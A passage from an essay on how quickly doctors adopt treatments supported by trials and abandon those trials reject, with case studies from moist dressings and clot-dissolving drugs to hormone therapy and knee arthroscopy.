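Moist gauze also makes it harder to tell which surgeons had accepted the finding. Most of the surgeons who did not choose wet-to-dry for the open surgical wound chose moist gauze. They may have agreed that wounds should stay moist but doubted that they needed a new product. *Wet-to-Dry Gauze Dressings* argues that gauze does not reliably stay moist, but a surgeon could choose an unreliable method and still accept the idea behind it.

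Nobody seems to have tracked the share of suitable wounds treated with moist dressings from year to year, so no country has an uptake curve. The available evidence consists of general descriptions. In 2001, *Moist Wound Healing with Occlusive Dressings* said that many clinicians had been slow to accept the technique. In 2019, Madden and Stark found that simply covering long-lasting wounds with absorbent material was still widespread in Britain. Yet *Wet-to-Dry Gauze Dressings* says that British nurses did not use the wet-to-dry method at all, so two countries with access to the same research had abandoned the old practice to different degrees.

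Uptake of moist dressings could have been at least half in 2012 even if gauze was the most common hospital dressing, as the review states. The various modern dressings together may have covered more wounds than gauze did. The review also describes gauze as appropriate for many wounds, and patients with those wounds should not be counted as eligible for moist dressings.

### What the clinical trials support

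The pig experiment showed that skin grows back faster over a shallow, fresh wound if the surface stays moist. Companies soon began selling dressings for chronic wounds, such as leg ulcers and pressure ulcers, which go unhealed for a long time. These wounds usually have an underlying cause that a dressing does not treat, such as diabetes or poor circulation. The pigs were young, and Davis and colleagues report that researchers still find it difficult to keep a wound from healing in a healthy pig.

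Madden and Stark include moist healing of chronic wounds among the popular ideas in wound care that lack strong scientific support. Regulators classed most dressings as low-risk devices, so companies could sell them based on laboratory or animal studies. Trials were few and often poor. A review of randomised trials in wound care found that most fell short of international standards and that a quarter did not disclose who had paid for them. *Does Evidence Permeate All Surgical Areas Equally?*, which compares wound care with breast cancer care, describes evidence-based decisions as less common in wound care than in many other areas of medicine.

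Bolton reads the trials much more favourably, and argues that they show faster healing, less pain and fewer infections in both fresh and chronic wounds. The disagreement is partly about which dressings count as moist. A randomised trial published by Dirk Ubbink and colleagues in 2008 found no overall healing advantage for modern dressings over gauze in surgical patients with open wounds. Bolton objects that the trial grouped dressings that hold in moisture with others that do not. When the same researchers compared types of dressing separately, wounds under hydrocolloids healed seven days faster.

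The objection is fair, but it does not justify preferring modern dressings as a group. A surgeon choosing between gauze and "modern dressings" in 2008 had no good reason to expect faster healing from whichever modern product the hospital stocked. The donor-site results also fit the narrower biological claim well, because donor sites are the wounds in ordinary surgery most like the shallow wounds in the pigs.

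Scepticism about new dressings was often justified. Madden and Stark cite a review of publicly funded trials across medicine in which new treatments beat established ones only about half the time, and usually by a small margin. Wound care also adopted some treatments hastily. Nurses widely used silver dressings on wounds without full signs of infection, partly because of a theory called "critical colonisation" that specialists have since dropped for lack of evidence. Suction dressings became a regular treatment for chronic wounds without good trials to support them. Meanwhile, many patients with venous leg ulcers did not get compression bandages, which do have good evidence.

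Pain is a stronger argument against dry gauze than slow healing. Even Knudsen and Snitker, who found no gain in healing speed, thought a pad that did not stick was an advantage. Doctors knew before the pig experiment that tearing out dried gauze hurt, because army surgeons had complained about it during the First World War. Surgeons were still ordering wet-to-dry dressings for clean wounds more than eighty years later. That delay is harder to excuse than the slow uptake of moist dressings, but it had little to do with disbelief in a surprising result.

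The history of moist dressings shows only part of the delay in accepting a counterintuitive finding. For shallow wounds, it is reasonable to measure the delay from 1963, when evidence from both pigs and people supported the finding. Hydrocolloid dressings reached the British market 19 years later, but it is not known how long it then took for half of such wounds to have a moist dressing. For chronic wounds, measuring from the 1962 pig experiment would overstate the delay, because it would include years when doctors did not yet have good evidence to act on.

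## How quickly doctors start what trials support

For treatments tested in large trials since the 1970s, researchers can often date both the evidence and doctors' response to it, which is rarely possible for handwashing, bloodletting or moist dressings. The standard example of a slow response is clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks.

### Clot-dissolving drugs

Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Streptokinase, a drug injected into a vein, can dissolve the clot. Researchers ran 33 trials of the drug between 1959 and 1988, but most were too small to show whether it saved lives.

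In 1992 Elliott Antman and colleagues compared 30 years of expert advice in review articles and textbooks with the trial evidence available when the advice was published. They tracked that evidence using cumulative meta-analysis, which pools all the trials so far and repeats the calculation whenever a new one appears. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, more than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for selected patients, until 13 years after the pooled trials would have shown a benefit. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. Balas and Boren drew on this study for part of their 17-year figure.

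The 13 years began in 1973. A companion paper, *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992), found that the benefit of streptokinase became statistically significant that year, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The odds of death were 26 percent lower with the drug. Another 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and hardly changed the estimate.

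No doctor in 1973 had seen this result, because nobody had pooled the trials. Researchers published pooled results in 1982 and 1985, but the 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit as not established.

Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, argue that 1973 is too early even for someone who had pooled the trials. Recalculating after every trial creates many chances for a false alarm. If a drug does nothing and each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, testing after each of five equal batches of data gives about a 14 percent chance of at least one, and testing after each of ten gives 19 percent. Boesen and Gluud therefore used a threshold that is very strict when there are few patients and relaxes as more join, and they allowed for disagreement between the trials. By this test, the evidence became conclusive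 in 1985, at the end of a trial called ISAM.

Boesen and Gluud doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with the blood thinner heparin, others with sugar solution or no treatment. Some counted deaths after three weeks and others after six months, and in several the doctors knew who was getting the drug. When Boesen and Gluud kept only the trials with a placebo or an untreated group, the benefit reached ordinary statistical significance only with the addition of GISSI, an Italian trial of almost 12,000 patients published in 1986. They had not registered their analysis in advance, so they could have chosen settings that suited them, but none of the alternatives they report moves the date of significance back anywhere near 1973.

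The researchers who pooled the trials in 1985 wrote that no plausible bias could explain the benefit. They still ran ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients, because they thought doctors needed a large trial to confirm it. Cardiologists who also waited for one were hardly ignoring the evidence. In the 1970s, cardiologists were also still arguing about whether the clot caused the heart attack or formed afterwards.

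Doctors quickly adopted clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks once large trials supported them. In a survey of British hospital consultants in early 1987, 2 percent said they used the drugs routinely. Two years later, about six months after the ISIS-2 results, 68 percent did. The share who used them rarely or never fell from 53 to 3 percent.

These consultants were describing their own habits, and far fewer patients were getting the drugs. *Translation of clinical trials into practice* (Woods, 1996), a study of 4,035 patients in eleven European countries, reported that still only a minority of people admitted with a heart attack received them. Many of the others could not have been treated, because they arrived too late, were at risk of bleeding or had an unclear diagnosis. The minority who got the drugs could therefore still have been most of those eligible. *Diffusion of thrombolysis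 for acute myocardial infarction from 1981 to 2000* (2004) allowed for this by comparing English sales of the drugs with an estimate of need adjusted for contraindications and difficult diagnoses.

The table gives the lag in years from three starting points.

| Clock starts at | Most experts recommend it (about 1986) | Most British consultants use it routinely (by early 1989) | Half of European heart attack patients (not by 1994) |
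| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight trials, pooled in hindsight (1973) | 13 | at most 16 | more than 20 |
| First pooled results in print (1982) | 4 | at most 7 | more than 11 |
| GISSI (1986) | 0 | at most 3 | more than 7 |

The experts changed their advice at about the time GISSI appeared, which suggests that they were responding to one large trial rather than responding 13 years late to eight small ones. About three years is a much easier estimate to defend than 13 for how long doctors took to accept the drugs.

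The choice of starting date also affects the result of applying Balas and Boren's method to these drugs. The method gives 45 years when counting from 1971, but would have given seven and a half years for the same uptake when counting from GISSI in 1986.

### Steroids before birth and antibiotics for ulcers

Babies born very early often cannot breathe properly because their lungs are immature. In 1972 Graham Liggins and Ross Howie in New Zealand published a randomised trial of 282 women who were likely to give birth early. Injecting the mothers with a steroid cut the share of babies with serious breathing trouble from 26 to 9 percent, and fewer babies died. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended the treatment for nearly all women at risk of early delivery. At that time fewer than one in five American women who could have benefited were getting it.

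The recommendation came 22 years after the trial, and the treatment took even longer to reach half of eligible women. Counting from 1972 is harsh, since the trial was small and its benefit for breathing was confined to babies born before 32 weeks. Doctors also worried that steroids would cause infections or harm the child's development, and it takes years of follow-up to find out. But a 1990 review pooled a dozen trials and found a clear benefit, and four years later most American obstetricians were still not giving the injection. The drug was cheap and already in every hospital, so neither cost nor supply explains much of the delay.

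Stomach ulcers are a better test of how quickly doctors act on a finding that contradicts their beliefs. In the early 1980s, doctors blamed ulcers on acid and stress, and most thought bacteria could not survive long in the stomach. Patients took acid-reducing drugs, and their ulcers usually came back when they stopped. In 1984, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in nearly all of their ulcer patients in Perth. If the bacterium caused the ulcers, a short course of antibiotics might cure a disease that doctors had been treating for life.

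The 1984 report showed that the bacterium and the ulcers occurred together, but not whether one caused the other. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium and developed an inflamed stomach, but not an ulcer. Better evidence came in 1988 from a trial in which Marshall's team tried to kill the bacterium in 100 patients with ulcers just below the stomach. Healed ulcers came back within a year in 21 percent of the patients who had lost the bacterium and 84 percent of those who still had it. An NIH panel recommended antibiotics in February 1994.

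The recommendation therefore came ten years after the discovery and six years after the trial. Six years is the fairer measure of the response to evidence that antibiotics worked, and it is short for a finding so at odds with the textbooks. The NIH panels on ulcers and on premature birth both met in early 1994, but that date depended on scheduling, so it is a rough guide to when specialists changed their minds and a worse guide to when patients got the drugs.

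### Dexamethasone for COVID-19

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. In early 2020 the World Health Organization advised against giving steroids routinely to COVID-19 patients outside trials, partly because steroids can weaken the body's defences against a virus. On 16 June 2020, the researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone had reduced the share of hospital patients who died within 28 days by 2.8 percentage points. The benefit was greater in patients who needed more help with breathing, and patients who needed no oxygen may have done worse on the drug. British guidelines changed the same day the results were announced.

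*Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19* (Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues, 2022) followed patients in 237 hospitals that together handled nearly half of British COVID-19 admissions. The share of patients on oxygen who received a steroid rose from 27.5 percent in the week before the announcement to between 75 and 80 percent by January 2021. The researchers fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the announcement, which showed use jumping from 29 to 49 percent on that date. Use then kept rising until it levelled off in October. About half of eligible patients were getting the treatment within days or weeks of the announcement.

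Doctors in the United States responded to the RECOVERY preprint on dexamethasone. *A learning health system approach to the COVID‐19 pandemic* (McCreary, Kip and colleagues, 2022) plotted weekly use of the drug in 22 hospitals in Pennsylvania and New York. Use among patients on oxygen rose steeply around 22 June 2020, when the preprint appeared, and did not rise further when the journal article was published.

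These hospitals had prepared to change treatment quickly. A committee reviewed new evidence every week or two and could change the treatment rules for all of them at once. It issued 45 versions of its guideline in about 15 months, built the rules into the electronic records that doctors use to prescribe, and had pharmacists check the orders. Small community hospitals changed as fast as large teaching hospitals. The committee did not accept every treatment, and use of the heavily publicised drug hydroxychloroquine stayed below 6 percent. McCreary and colleagues were describing their own health system, so their praise for the committee deserves some caution, but the timing of the rise agrees with the British figures.

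Dexamethasone had a head start because more than a quarter of British patients on oxygen were already getting steroids, though some took them for another illness. So doctors were divided over the official advice. They also had no established treatment to give up.

Uptake was also incomplete. The odds of getting a steroid were about half as high for patients over 80 as for those under 50, even after Närhi and colleagues adjusted for illness and other differences. Only 84 of 155 pregnant women with moderate or severe COVID-19 received one. Doctors may have had good reasons to withhold steroids from some of these patients. They also gave steroids to 15 percent of the patients with no record of needing oxygen, a group the trial had suggested steroids might harm.

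Both treatments are cheap, familiar steroids that one doctor can order in a minute, but dexamethasone took weeks to reach half of eligible patients, while the steroids for premature birth took more than twenty years. The British trial had more than 6,000 patients in its dexamethasone comparison, and the 1972 trial had 282. In 2020 a new guideline came out within hours, and doctors everywhere were looking for something that worked against the same disease. An obstetrician in 1975 had one small foreign trial to go on, saw few very premature births in a year, and might never learn that an injection would have saved a particular baby.

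### Nine trials followed without knowing the outcome

All of these cases are well known because they involved either a scandalous delay or a triumph. A less biased way to measure adoption is to choose the trials first and look at uptake afterwards. Two related studies did this with surgical trials funded by the British government's Health Technology Assessment programme, using records of treatment funded by the National Health Service in England.

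Reeves, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of research evidence in orthopaedics*, studied the programme's three large trials on broken bones. For each trial, they counted treatments every six months and tested whether and when the trend changed. Schmidtke, Evison and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical implementation gap*, registered their plan in advance and searched 655 of the programme's reports for surgical trials with results that doctors could act on, meaning that a new treatment worked better than the alternative, or worked as well with lower costs and fewer side effects. They found nine such trials, including the three on broken bones, and followed the other six, starting as early as 2001 and ending in 2020. They also interviewed 25 people, including surgeons, family doctors and researchers from the trials.

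| Condition | What the trial favoured | What happened in England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken wrist | Wires instead of a metal plate | Use of wires began to rise at about the start of the trial in 2010, long before the report in 2015 |
| Broken upper arm | A sling instead of surgery | Sling use was already rising in 2011, four years before the report, and then levelled off |
| Broken ankle, over 60 | A close-fitting cast instead of surgery | Operations kept increasing after the report in 2016 |
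| Feeding after a stroke | A tube through the nose instead of the abdominal wall | Use of abdominal tubes began to fall in 2013, eight years after the results |
| Bulging abdominal aorta | Repair from inside the artery instead of open surgery | Inside repair spread quickly after the first results in 2004 and declined from 2016 |
| Worn knee joint | Resurfacing the kneecap during a knee replacement | Resurfacing was slowly increasing before the results |
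| Acid reflux | Keyhole surgery instead of continued medication | Surgery declined from 2008 |
| Varicose veins (earlier trial) | Surgery instead of conservative treatment | Traditional surgery fell from about 95 to 10 percent of procedures |
| Varicose veins (later trial) | Laser treatment instead of surgery or injected foam | Laser use rose before the results, then a similar treatment overtook it |

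By the researchers' count, practice changed in the direction the trial supported in five of the nine cases. In three of the five (wrist, upper arm and knee), the change began before the trial was published. Only the feeding tube and aorta repair cases give an ordinary adoption lag, and both lags measure the time until practice began to change, not until the change reached half of patients.

Reeves and colleagues describe a "rising tide" that plausibly explains why practice so often changed before trial results appeared. When surgeons begin to doubt a treatment, some use it less and others seek funding to test it. Some trials therefore confirm a change that is already under way, and their results surprise few surgeons. The evidence for the upper arm is weaker than Reeves and colleagues suggest. They write that the trend began before the trial did, but the trial started in 2008 and their data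 start in 2011.

The ankle data end about a year after the report, so the result is censored and does not show that doctors refused to adopt the new cast. The hospital codes also do not separate the new cast from an ordinary one. Reeves and colleagues could count operations but not the share of patients who had an operation.

Schmidtke and colleagues give the delay for feeding tubes as a decade in their summary and as at least eight years in their text, and the dates support eight. The trial, published in 2005, compared nasal and abdominal tubes in 321 stroke patients and found that the abdominal tube worked no better and caused more side effects. The earlier trial that had supported the abdominal tube had 30 patients. Staff objected to the nasal tube because confused patients pulled it out, a sensible practical concern that the 2005 trial had not dealt with. Many nurses thought it unethical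 to restrain these patients, but a 2007 study gave staff more confidence that mild restraint was acceptable.

Doctors followed the evidence most closely in aorta repair, though less closely than Schmidtke and colleagues claim. Deaths within 30 days were lower after repair from inside the artery, and use of that method climbed steeply. A follow-up in 2010 found no lasting difference in deaths, and one in 2016 found more deaths after eight years among patients who had this type of repair. Use fell from 2016, as one would expect, but its steep growth had already slowed in 2008, two years before the follow-up that is supposed to explain the slowdown. Shorter hospital stays and heavy promotion by manufacturers also contributed to the early enthusiasm.

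The knee figures show how a trend can come from the way operations are recorded. In the national joint registry, the share of knee replacements that included kneecap resurfacing rose slowly, from 33 percent in 2007 to 39 percent in 2019. Hospital data show a steep rise from 2015, but for several years around then hospitals received extra money for knee replacements coded as including resurfacing.

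Schmidtke and colleagues count both varicose vein trials as failures to change practice. The later trial favoured closing the vein with heat from a laser. Counting it as a failure seems wrong, because surgeons moved to using heat from radio waves, which works in the same way and which a Danish trial had found better in 2011.

The decline in reflux surgery is harder to excuse, because a second large trial repeated the finding in 2011 and the number of operations kept falling. Surgeons see only the patients whom family doctors refer, and family doctors already had tablets that one described as "relatively cheap as chips".

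Schmidtke and colleagues concluded from their interviews that surgeons and guideline writers weigh all the evidence and usually have plausible reasons for not following a single trial. That fits the feeding tubes and the varicose veins. However, they recruited interviewees by starting with the trials' authors and asking each person to suggest others, and people can find a plausible reason for almost anything in hindsight. The hospital records show only that publication of a sound trial was followed by a prompt change in its favour in one case out of nine.

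Interviews with surgeons who have not changed suggest less flattering reasons for delay. A trial in 2015 found that closing a long abdominal wound with small, closely spaced stitches led to fewer hernias than the usual large ones, and European guidelines recommended small stitches the same year. Lawday, Mattick and Bethune (2024), in *Does randomised evidence alter clinical practise?*, interviewed nine surgeons at one English hospital in 2019. Three used small stitches routinely, three occasionally and three never. One knew of the trial but hadn't really read it. Another said that neither technique in the trial was the one they used. Several feared being blamed if a wound came apart after they had tried something new. Some said they would switch if an official body told them to, although the guidelines had recommended small stitches four years earlier. Lawday and colleagues picked this trial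 because surgeons had been slow to follow it, so their study helps explain delay but can't show how common it is.

### From trial to guideline

Official recommendations now seem to follow trials much faster than half of the experts in Antman's study did. In *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates*, Borchert, Wullenweber and colleagues (2025) examined every update to Germany's national cancer guidelines from 2022 to 2024. They used software to match the guidelines with trial reports, checked the matches by hand, and found 22 newly recommended treatments. Recommendations based on a phase III trial, the large kind usually used to establish whether a treatment works, came an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published. Those based only on earlier and smaller trials took an average of 3 years. The average time from the start of the first trial in people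 was about nine years, most of it spent on the research itself.

The lags vary widely. One treatment had a lag of almost 12 years after its trial, while a few entered a guideline before their trial results were in print.

The average probably underestimates the delay for all good trials, because Borchert and colleagues could time only treatments that a guideline had accepted. Only 12 of the 34 guidelines were updated in those three years, so treatments waiting for one of the other 22 are missing too. The figures also cannot show that guidelines have become faster, because the Antman study measured the delay from pooled results that nobody had calculated, while Borchert's study measured it from a published trial.

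Doctors can also take years to follow a recommendation. For dexamethasone, British guidelines and practice changed together. But England's national stroke guidelines recommended the nasal feeding tube in 2008, three years after the trial, and use of the abdominal tube did not begin to fall for another five years.

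## How quickly doctors stop what trials reject

Many large trials test treatments that doctors already use, and some of those treatments fail. The doctors who used them had a good trial to respond to, unlike the doctors who gave up bloodletting.

### How common reversals are

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered the original articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of 7,036 articles, 3,017 reported a randomised trial of a medical practice. The practice was new in 1,373 of these trials and already in use in the other 1,644. In 415 of the trials of practices already in use, the practice seemed no better than an older or lesser alternative. The researchers dropped 19 of these cases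 because a systematic review contradicted the trial, and counted the other 396 as reversals.

The 396 reversals make up 13 percent of the randomised trials but 24 percent of the trials that tested an established practice. The second figure is more useful, because a trial of a new practice cannot produce a reversal. Researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, so the 24 percent figure does not mean that a quarter of medicine is worthless.

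The count also includes reversals with weak evidence. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals, or 13 percent of the trials of established practices. For the other 187, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. One of the listed reversals is yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Deaths from breast cancer were 17 percent lower in the screened group, with a margin of error from 34 percent lower to 4 percent higher, so the trial did not rule out a worthwhile benefit. Another reversal is based on a sleeping pill trial with 46 patients. A trial of long compression stockings in 2,527 stroke patients is a stronger example. Blood clots were about as common with the stockings as without them, and side effects were more common with them.

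The list shows what trials found, but whether doctors stopped is a separate question that needs records of use.

### Tight blood-sugar control

Very ill people often have high blood sugar even without diabetes, and doctors traditionally thought this might be a protective response to stress. But in a 2001 trial in one surgical intensive care unit in Leuven, Belgium, staff used insulin to keep some patients' blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), roughly the normal range, and fewer of those patients died. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organisations then pushed for early adoption of this treatment in medical as well as surgical units.

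The Leuven team could not repeat the result in their own medical unit. Their second trial, published in 2006, found a benefit only in patients who stayed more than three days. The NICE-SUGAR trial, published in March 2009, covered 6,104 patients. According to the Society of Hospital Medicine's summary, 28 percent of patients under tight blood sugar control died within 90 days, compared with 25 percent under looser control. Severely low blood sugar, which can damage the brain, affected 7 percent of the tight-control group and less than 1 percent of the other.

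Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. They classified each patient by the most abnormal glucose reading on the first day. Before the Leuven trial was published, 17.2 percent of patients were in the tight range and 3 percent had a reading below 70 mg/dL. Afterward, the share in the tight range grew by a relative 1.7 percent each quarter, and the share with low readings grew by a relative 2.5 percent. If those increases compounded until early 2009, about 28 percent of patients were in the tight range by then and about 6 percent had low readings.

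After NICE-SUGAR, the share of patients in the tight blood sugar range did not fall. Low blood sugar readings dropped by 22 percent at once and then stayed level. Niven and colleagues conclude that American intensive care units did little or nothing to give up tight control.

That may be too harsh, because a first-day reading is a poor guide to the staff's target. Before the Leuven trial, one patient in six already counted as tightly controlled, and many of them probably just had normal blood sugar. The immediate fall in low readings suggests that staff became more careful with insulin. Perhaps they kept the old target but pursued it less aggressively, or they raised the target and the first-day readings were too crude to show it.

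Data from Australia and New Zealand support this doubt. In *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR trial*, Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues (2013) found that none of the 49 units they studied practised tight control in the two years before the trial or the two years after, so the units had no such practice to abandon. Yet about a quarter of their patients had an average first-day reading below roughly 115 mg/dL. Average blood sugar across all patients was 143 mg/dL before the trial and 145 after it, almost the same as in the trial's looser group.

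In an earlier survey, 41 percent of Australian and New Zealand intensive care units said they had adopted tight blood sugar control for at least some patients. In Germany, 65 percent of units believed they were using it for patients with sepsis, but only 6 percent of those patients were in the tight range. Relying on what units said would therefore have suggested that they adopted tight control quickly, when they had hardly adopted it.

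*Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) reports that seven Dutch intensive care units changed how they controlled blood sugar between September 2008 and July 2014. Average blood sugar rose, and the shares of normal and low readings fell. Shifts followed both NICE-SUGAR and a 2012 revision of international guidelines, but they were more frequent after a unit had rewritten its own guideline. Seven units are too few to represent a country, but the pattern makes sense, because intensive care nurses adjust insulin according to a written protocol and may continue the old practice until somebody rewrites that protocol.

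### Hormone therapy after July 2002

Hormone therapy replaces the oestrogen that women lose at menopause and relieves hot flushes and night sweats. It usually includes a second hormone, a progestogen, to protect the womb from cancer. By the 1990s many doctors also prescribed it to prevent disease, because women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not. American prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999 and then levelled off, according to *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004).

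The Women's Health Initiative tested the belief in a large randomised trial. Its organisers stopped the combined-hormone part early, in July 2002, after an average follow-up of 5.2 years. Women on the hormones had more breast cancer, heart disease, strokes and blood clots than women on placebo. The hormone group had fewer hip fractures and less bowel cancer, but no overall benefit.

The response was fast. AHRQ, the US government's health care research agency, reports that prescriptions for all hormone therapy fell by 32 percent within nine months and by 43 percent within eighteen. Prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill and the one used in the trial, were 66 percent lower in the first half of 2003 than a year earlier. According to its manufacturer's figures, printed in American Medical News (2004), the number of users fell from 3.4 million before the trial to 700,000 by March 2004.

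Prescriptions for Premarin, which contains oestrogen alone, fell by 33 percent over the same year. The trial's oestrogen-only part was still running, so patients and doctors were cutting back on a drug that the new evidence did not cover.

*Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) tracked hormone use with a national survey in which interviewers asked to see prescription medicine containers. The table shows the percentage of postmenopausal women taking hormones.

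| Survey years | All ages | Aged 52 to 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2000 | 26.9 | 35.9 |
| 2001–2002 | 29.5 | 38.5 |
| 2003–2004 | 16.2 | 21.8 |
| 2005–2006 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| 2009–2010 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 2017–early 2020 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

Use of the combined pill therefore halved in less than a year, and use of hormone therapy as a whole halved in a little over two years. AHRQ states that almost half of postmenopausal women were on long-term hormones by the end of the 1990s, well above the survey's 27 percent. A forecaster measuring the fall needs to take the starting and ending figures from the same source.

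### Publicity, patients and promotion

An earlier trial, HERS, found in 1998 that combined hormones did not protect women who already had heart disease. Hormone use among women having mammograms in San Francisco then fell by about 1 percent a quarter. After July 2002 it fell by 18 percent a quarter. The 2002 trial got far more publicity, but it had also enrolled healthy women, so its results applied to more of the people taking hormones.

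*Average Household Exposure to Newspaper Coverage about the Harmful Effects* (Haas, Miglioretti and colleagues, 2007) linked greater exposure to newspaper coverage of hormone therapy's harms with a large decline in its use. The study used data on populations rather than individuals, so it could not show whether the women who read the stories were the ones who stopped.

Patients could act on the news themselves. *Changes in use of hormone replacement therapy after the report* (Lawton, Rose and colleagues, 2003) surveyed 734 New Zealand women who were taking hormones when the results came out. Within about six months, 423 of them (58 percent) had stopped. Of these, 132 had started again, 100 of them because their symptoms had returned. Those 132 were 31 percent of the women who stopped. The paper gives this figure as 18 percent, which is their share of all the women surveyed. Most of the women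 had talked to a health professional about hormones. The survey did not use a random sample, and some women would have stopped anyway.

Promotional spending fell along with prescriptions. AHRQ puts it at $71 million in the quarter before the results and 37 percent lower by early 2003. Spending on standard-dose Prempro fell 61 percent. Less promotion may have reduced prescribing, but falling demand also gave the company less reason to advertise, and the timing does not show which caused the other.

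Hormone use collapsed even though many specialists remained unconvinced by the trial. Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues (2011) note in *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* that obstetricians and gynaecologists wrote more than 70 percent of hormone prescriptions before the trial, and that about half of American gynaecologists still distrusted its results years later. Their own analysis suggests a connection between industry funding and the tone of articles about hormones. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites a study in which 50 percent of gynaecologists viewed the treatment favourably, compared with 29 percent of internists.

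### Second thoughts about hormones

Researchers later questioned how widely the 2002 results applied. Most women in the trial had started hormones long after menopause, when their risk of heart disease was already higher. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, a 2026 review, describes how subgroup analyses led to the "timing hypothesis", the idea that hormones are safer for women who start near menopause. Subgroup analyses are weaker evidence than the main result because each comparison includes fewer women, and making more comparisons creates more chances of a misleading difference.

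The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on these drugs in 2003. In November 2025 it announced that it would remove most of that warning. Some doctors supported the change and others worried that the process was flawed, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for six products, removing statements about heart disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning. It cited randomised studies in which women who started treatment within ten years of menopause had fewer deaths and fractures. The FDA revised the labels of three more products, all skin patches, on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

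The new labels still warn about heart disease and breast cancer, but outside the boxed warning. Oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining, according to RAPS's *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies*. The Medical Letter, an independent drug bulletin, expects use to rise among younger women and would welcome long-term safety data for this group.

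The belief that the trial overturned has not returned. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that advises American doctors on prevention, recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. But views on treating menopause symptoms have changed. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) reports a growing consensus that doctors should treat these symptoms rather than expect women to endure them.

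Prescribing of menopausal hormone therapy has begun to recover in at least one place. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) describes records of 103,488 women aged 40 to 69 in the Johns Hopkins health system. Quarterly orders stayed between 18 and 28 per 1,000 patients until the end of 2024, then reached 61 in early 2026. The increase began before the FDA acted. Nationally, use among women in their late forties and fifties fell between 2007 and 2023, according to *2007 to 2023 Saw Decline in Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026).

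Hormone therapy is therefore a poor example of doctors quickly getting the right answer. Stopping made sense for a woman of 65 who took the combined hormone pill to protect her heart, but it was less clearly right for a woman of 51 with severe night sweats. Her age group saw some of the steepest declines in use.

### Knee arthroscopy

Another well-known reversal came in July 2002, the same month as the hormone results. In arthroscopy, a surgeon inserts a camera and small instruments into a joint. Surgeons often used it to wash out and trim knees with osteoarthritis, in which the cartilage wears away. Bruce Moseley and colleagues published a trial comparing it with placebo surgery, in which patients had incisions but no treatment inside the joint. Arthroscopy did not relieve pain better than the placebo.

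Use of knee arthroscopy kept rising after the 2002 trial. *When taking a step back is a veritable leap forward* (Ardern, Paatela and colleagues, 2020) reports 634,925 arthroscopies of all joints in Finland from 1997 to 2016. The rate for knees peaked in 2006 and then declined steadily, and the rate for all joints together was lower in 2016 than in 1997. Use on knees therefore began to fall about four years after the trial, though the count includes knees with problems other than advanced arthritis, which the trial did not cover.

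Changes in billing codes also make it harder to count operations. Ardern and colleagues write that the most obvious early change was that surgeons increasingly billed the operations under different codes. A researcher who tracked only the old code could have reported a decline even if surgeons were operating as often as before.

Surgeons had some reason to wait, because the 2002 trial drew widespread criticism. Later trials gave consistent results, and British guidance advised against the operation for most patients with osteoarthritis. Even so, Barlow and Plant (2015), in *Why we still perform arthroscopy in knee osteoarthritis*, found more than 100 operations a year outside the guidance at one English hospital. Of the 26 surgeons there who answered a questionnaire in late 2012, a quarter did not know about the trials or the guidance, and about a third felt pressure to offer patients an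 operation short of a knee replacement.

Some of the obstacles had little to do with the evidence. A junior surgeon, explaining why they followed a senior's preference, said "He is the boss". Some surgeons avoided the X-ray that would have confirmed osteoarthritis, because the diagnosis would have made arthroscopy harder to justify. Another surgeon said it would be difficult to continue if colleagues had all stopped. These views come from one hospital, but they explain how surgeons can keep performing an operation after they stop believing it helps.

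The operation declined in Finland without a ban. The first surgeons stopped almost a decade before the government's advisory council recommended, in 2017, dropping it from public health care for worn knees, and several specialist societies went on endorsing it. Ardern and colleagues credit individual surgeons who followed the evidence, and perhaps family doctors who referred fewer patients. These researchers belong to a Finnish group that has studied arthroscopy for almost twenty years, so they know the field well but are hardly neutral about the influence of its trials.

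### Heart-rhythm drugs

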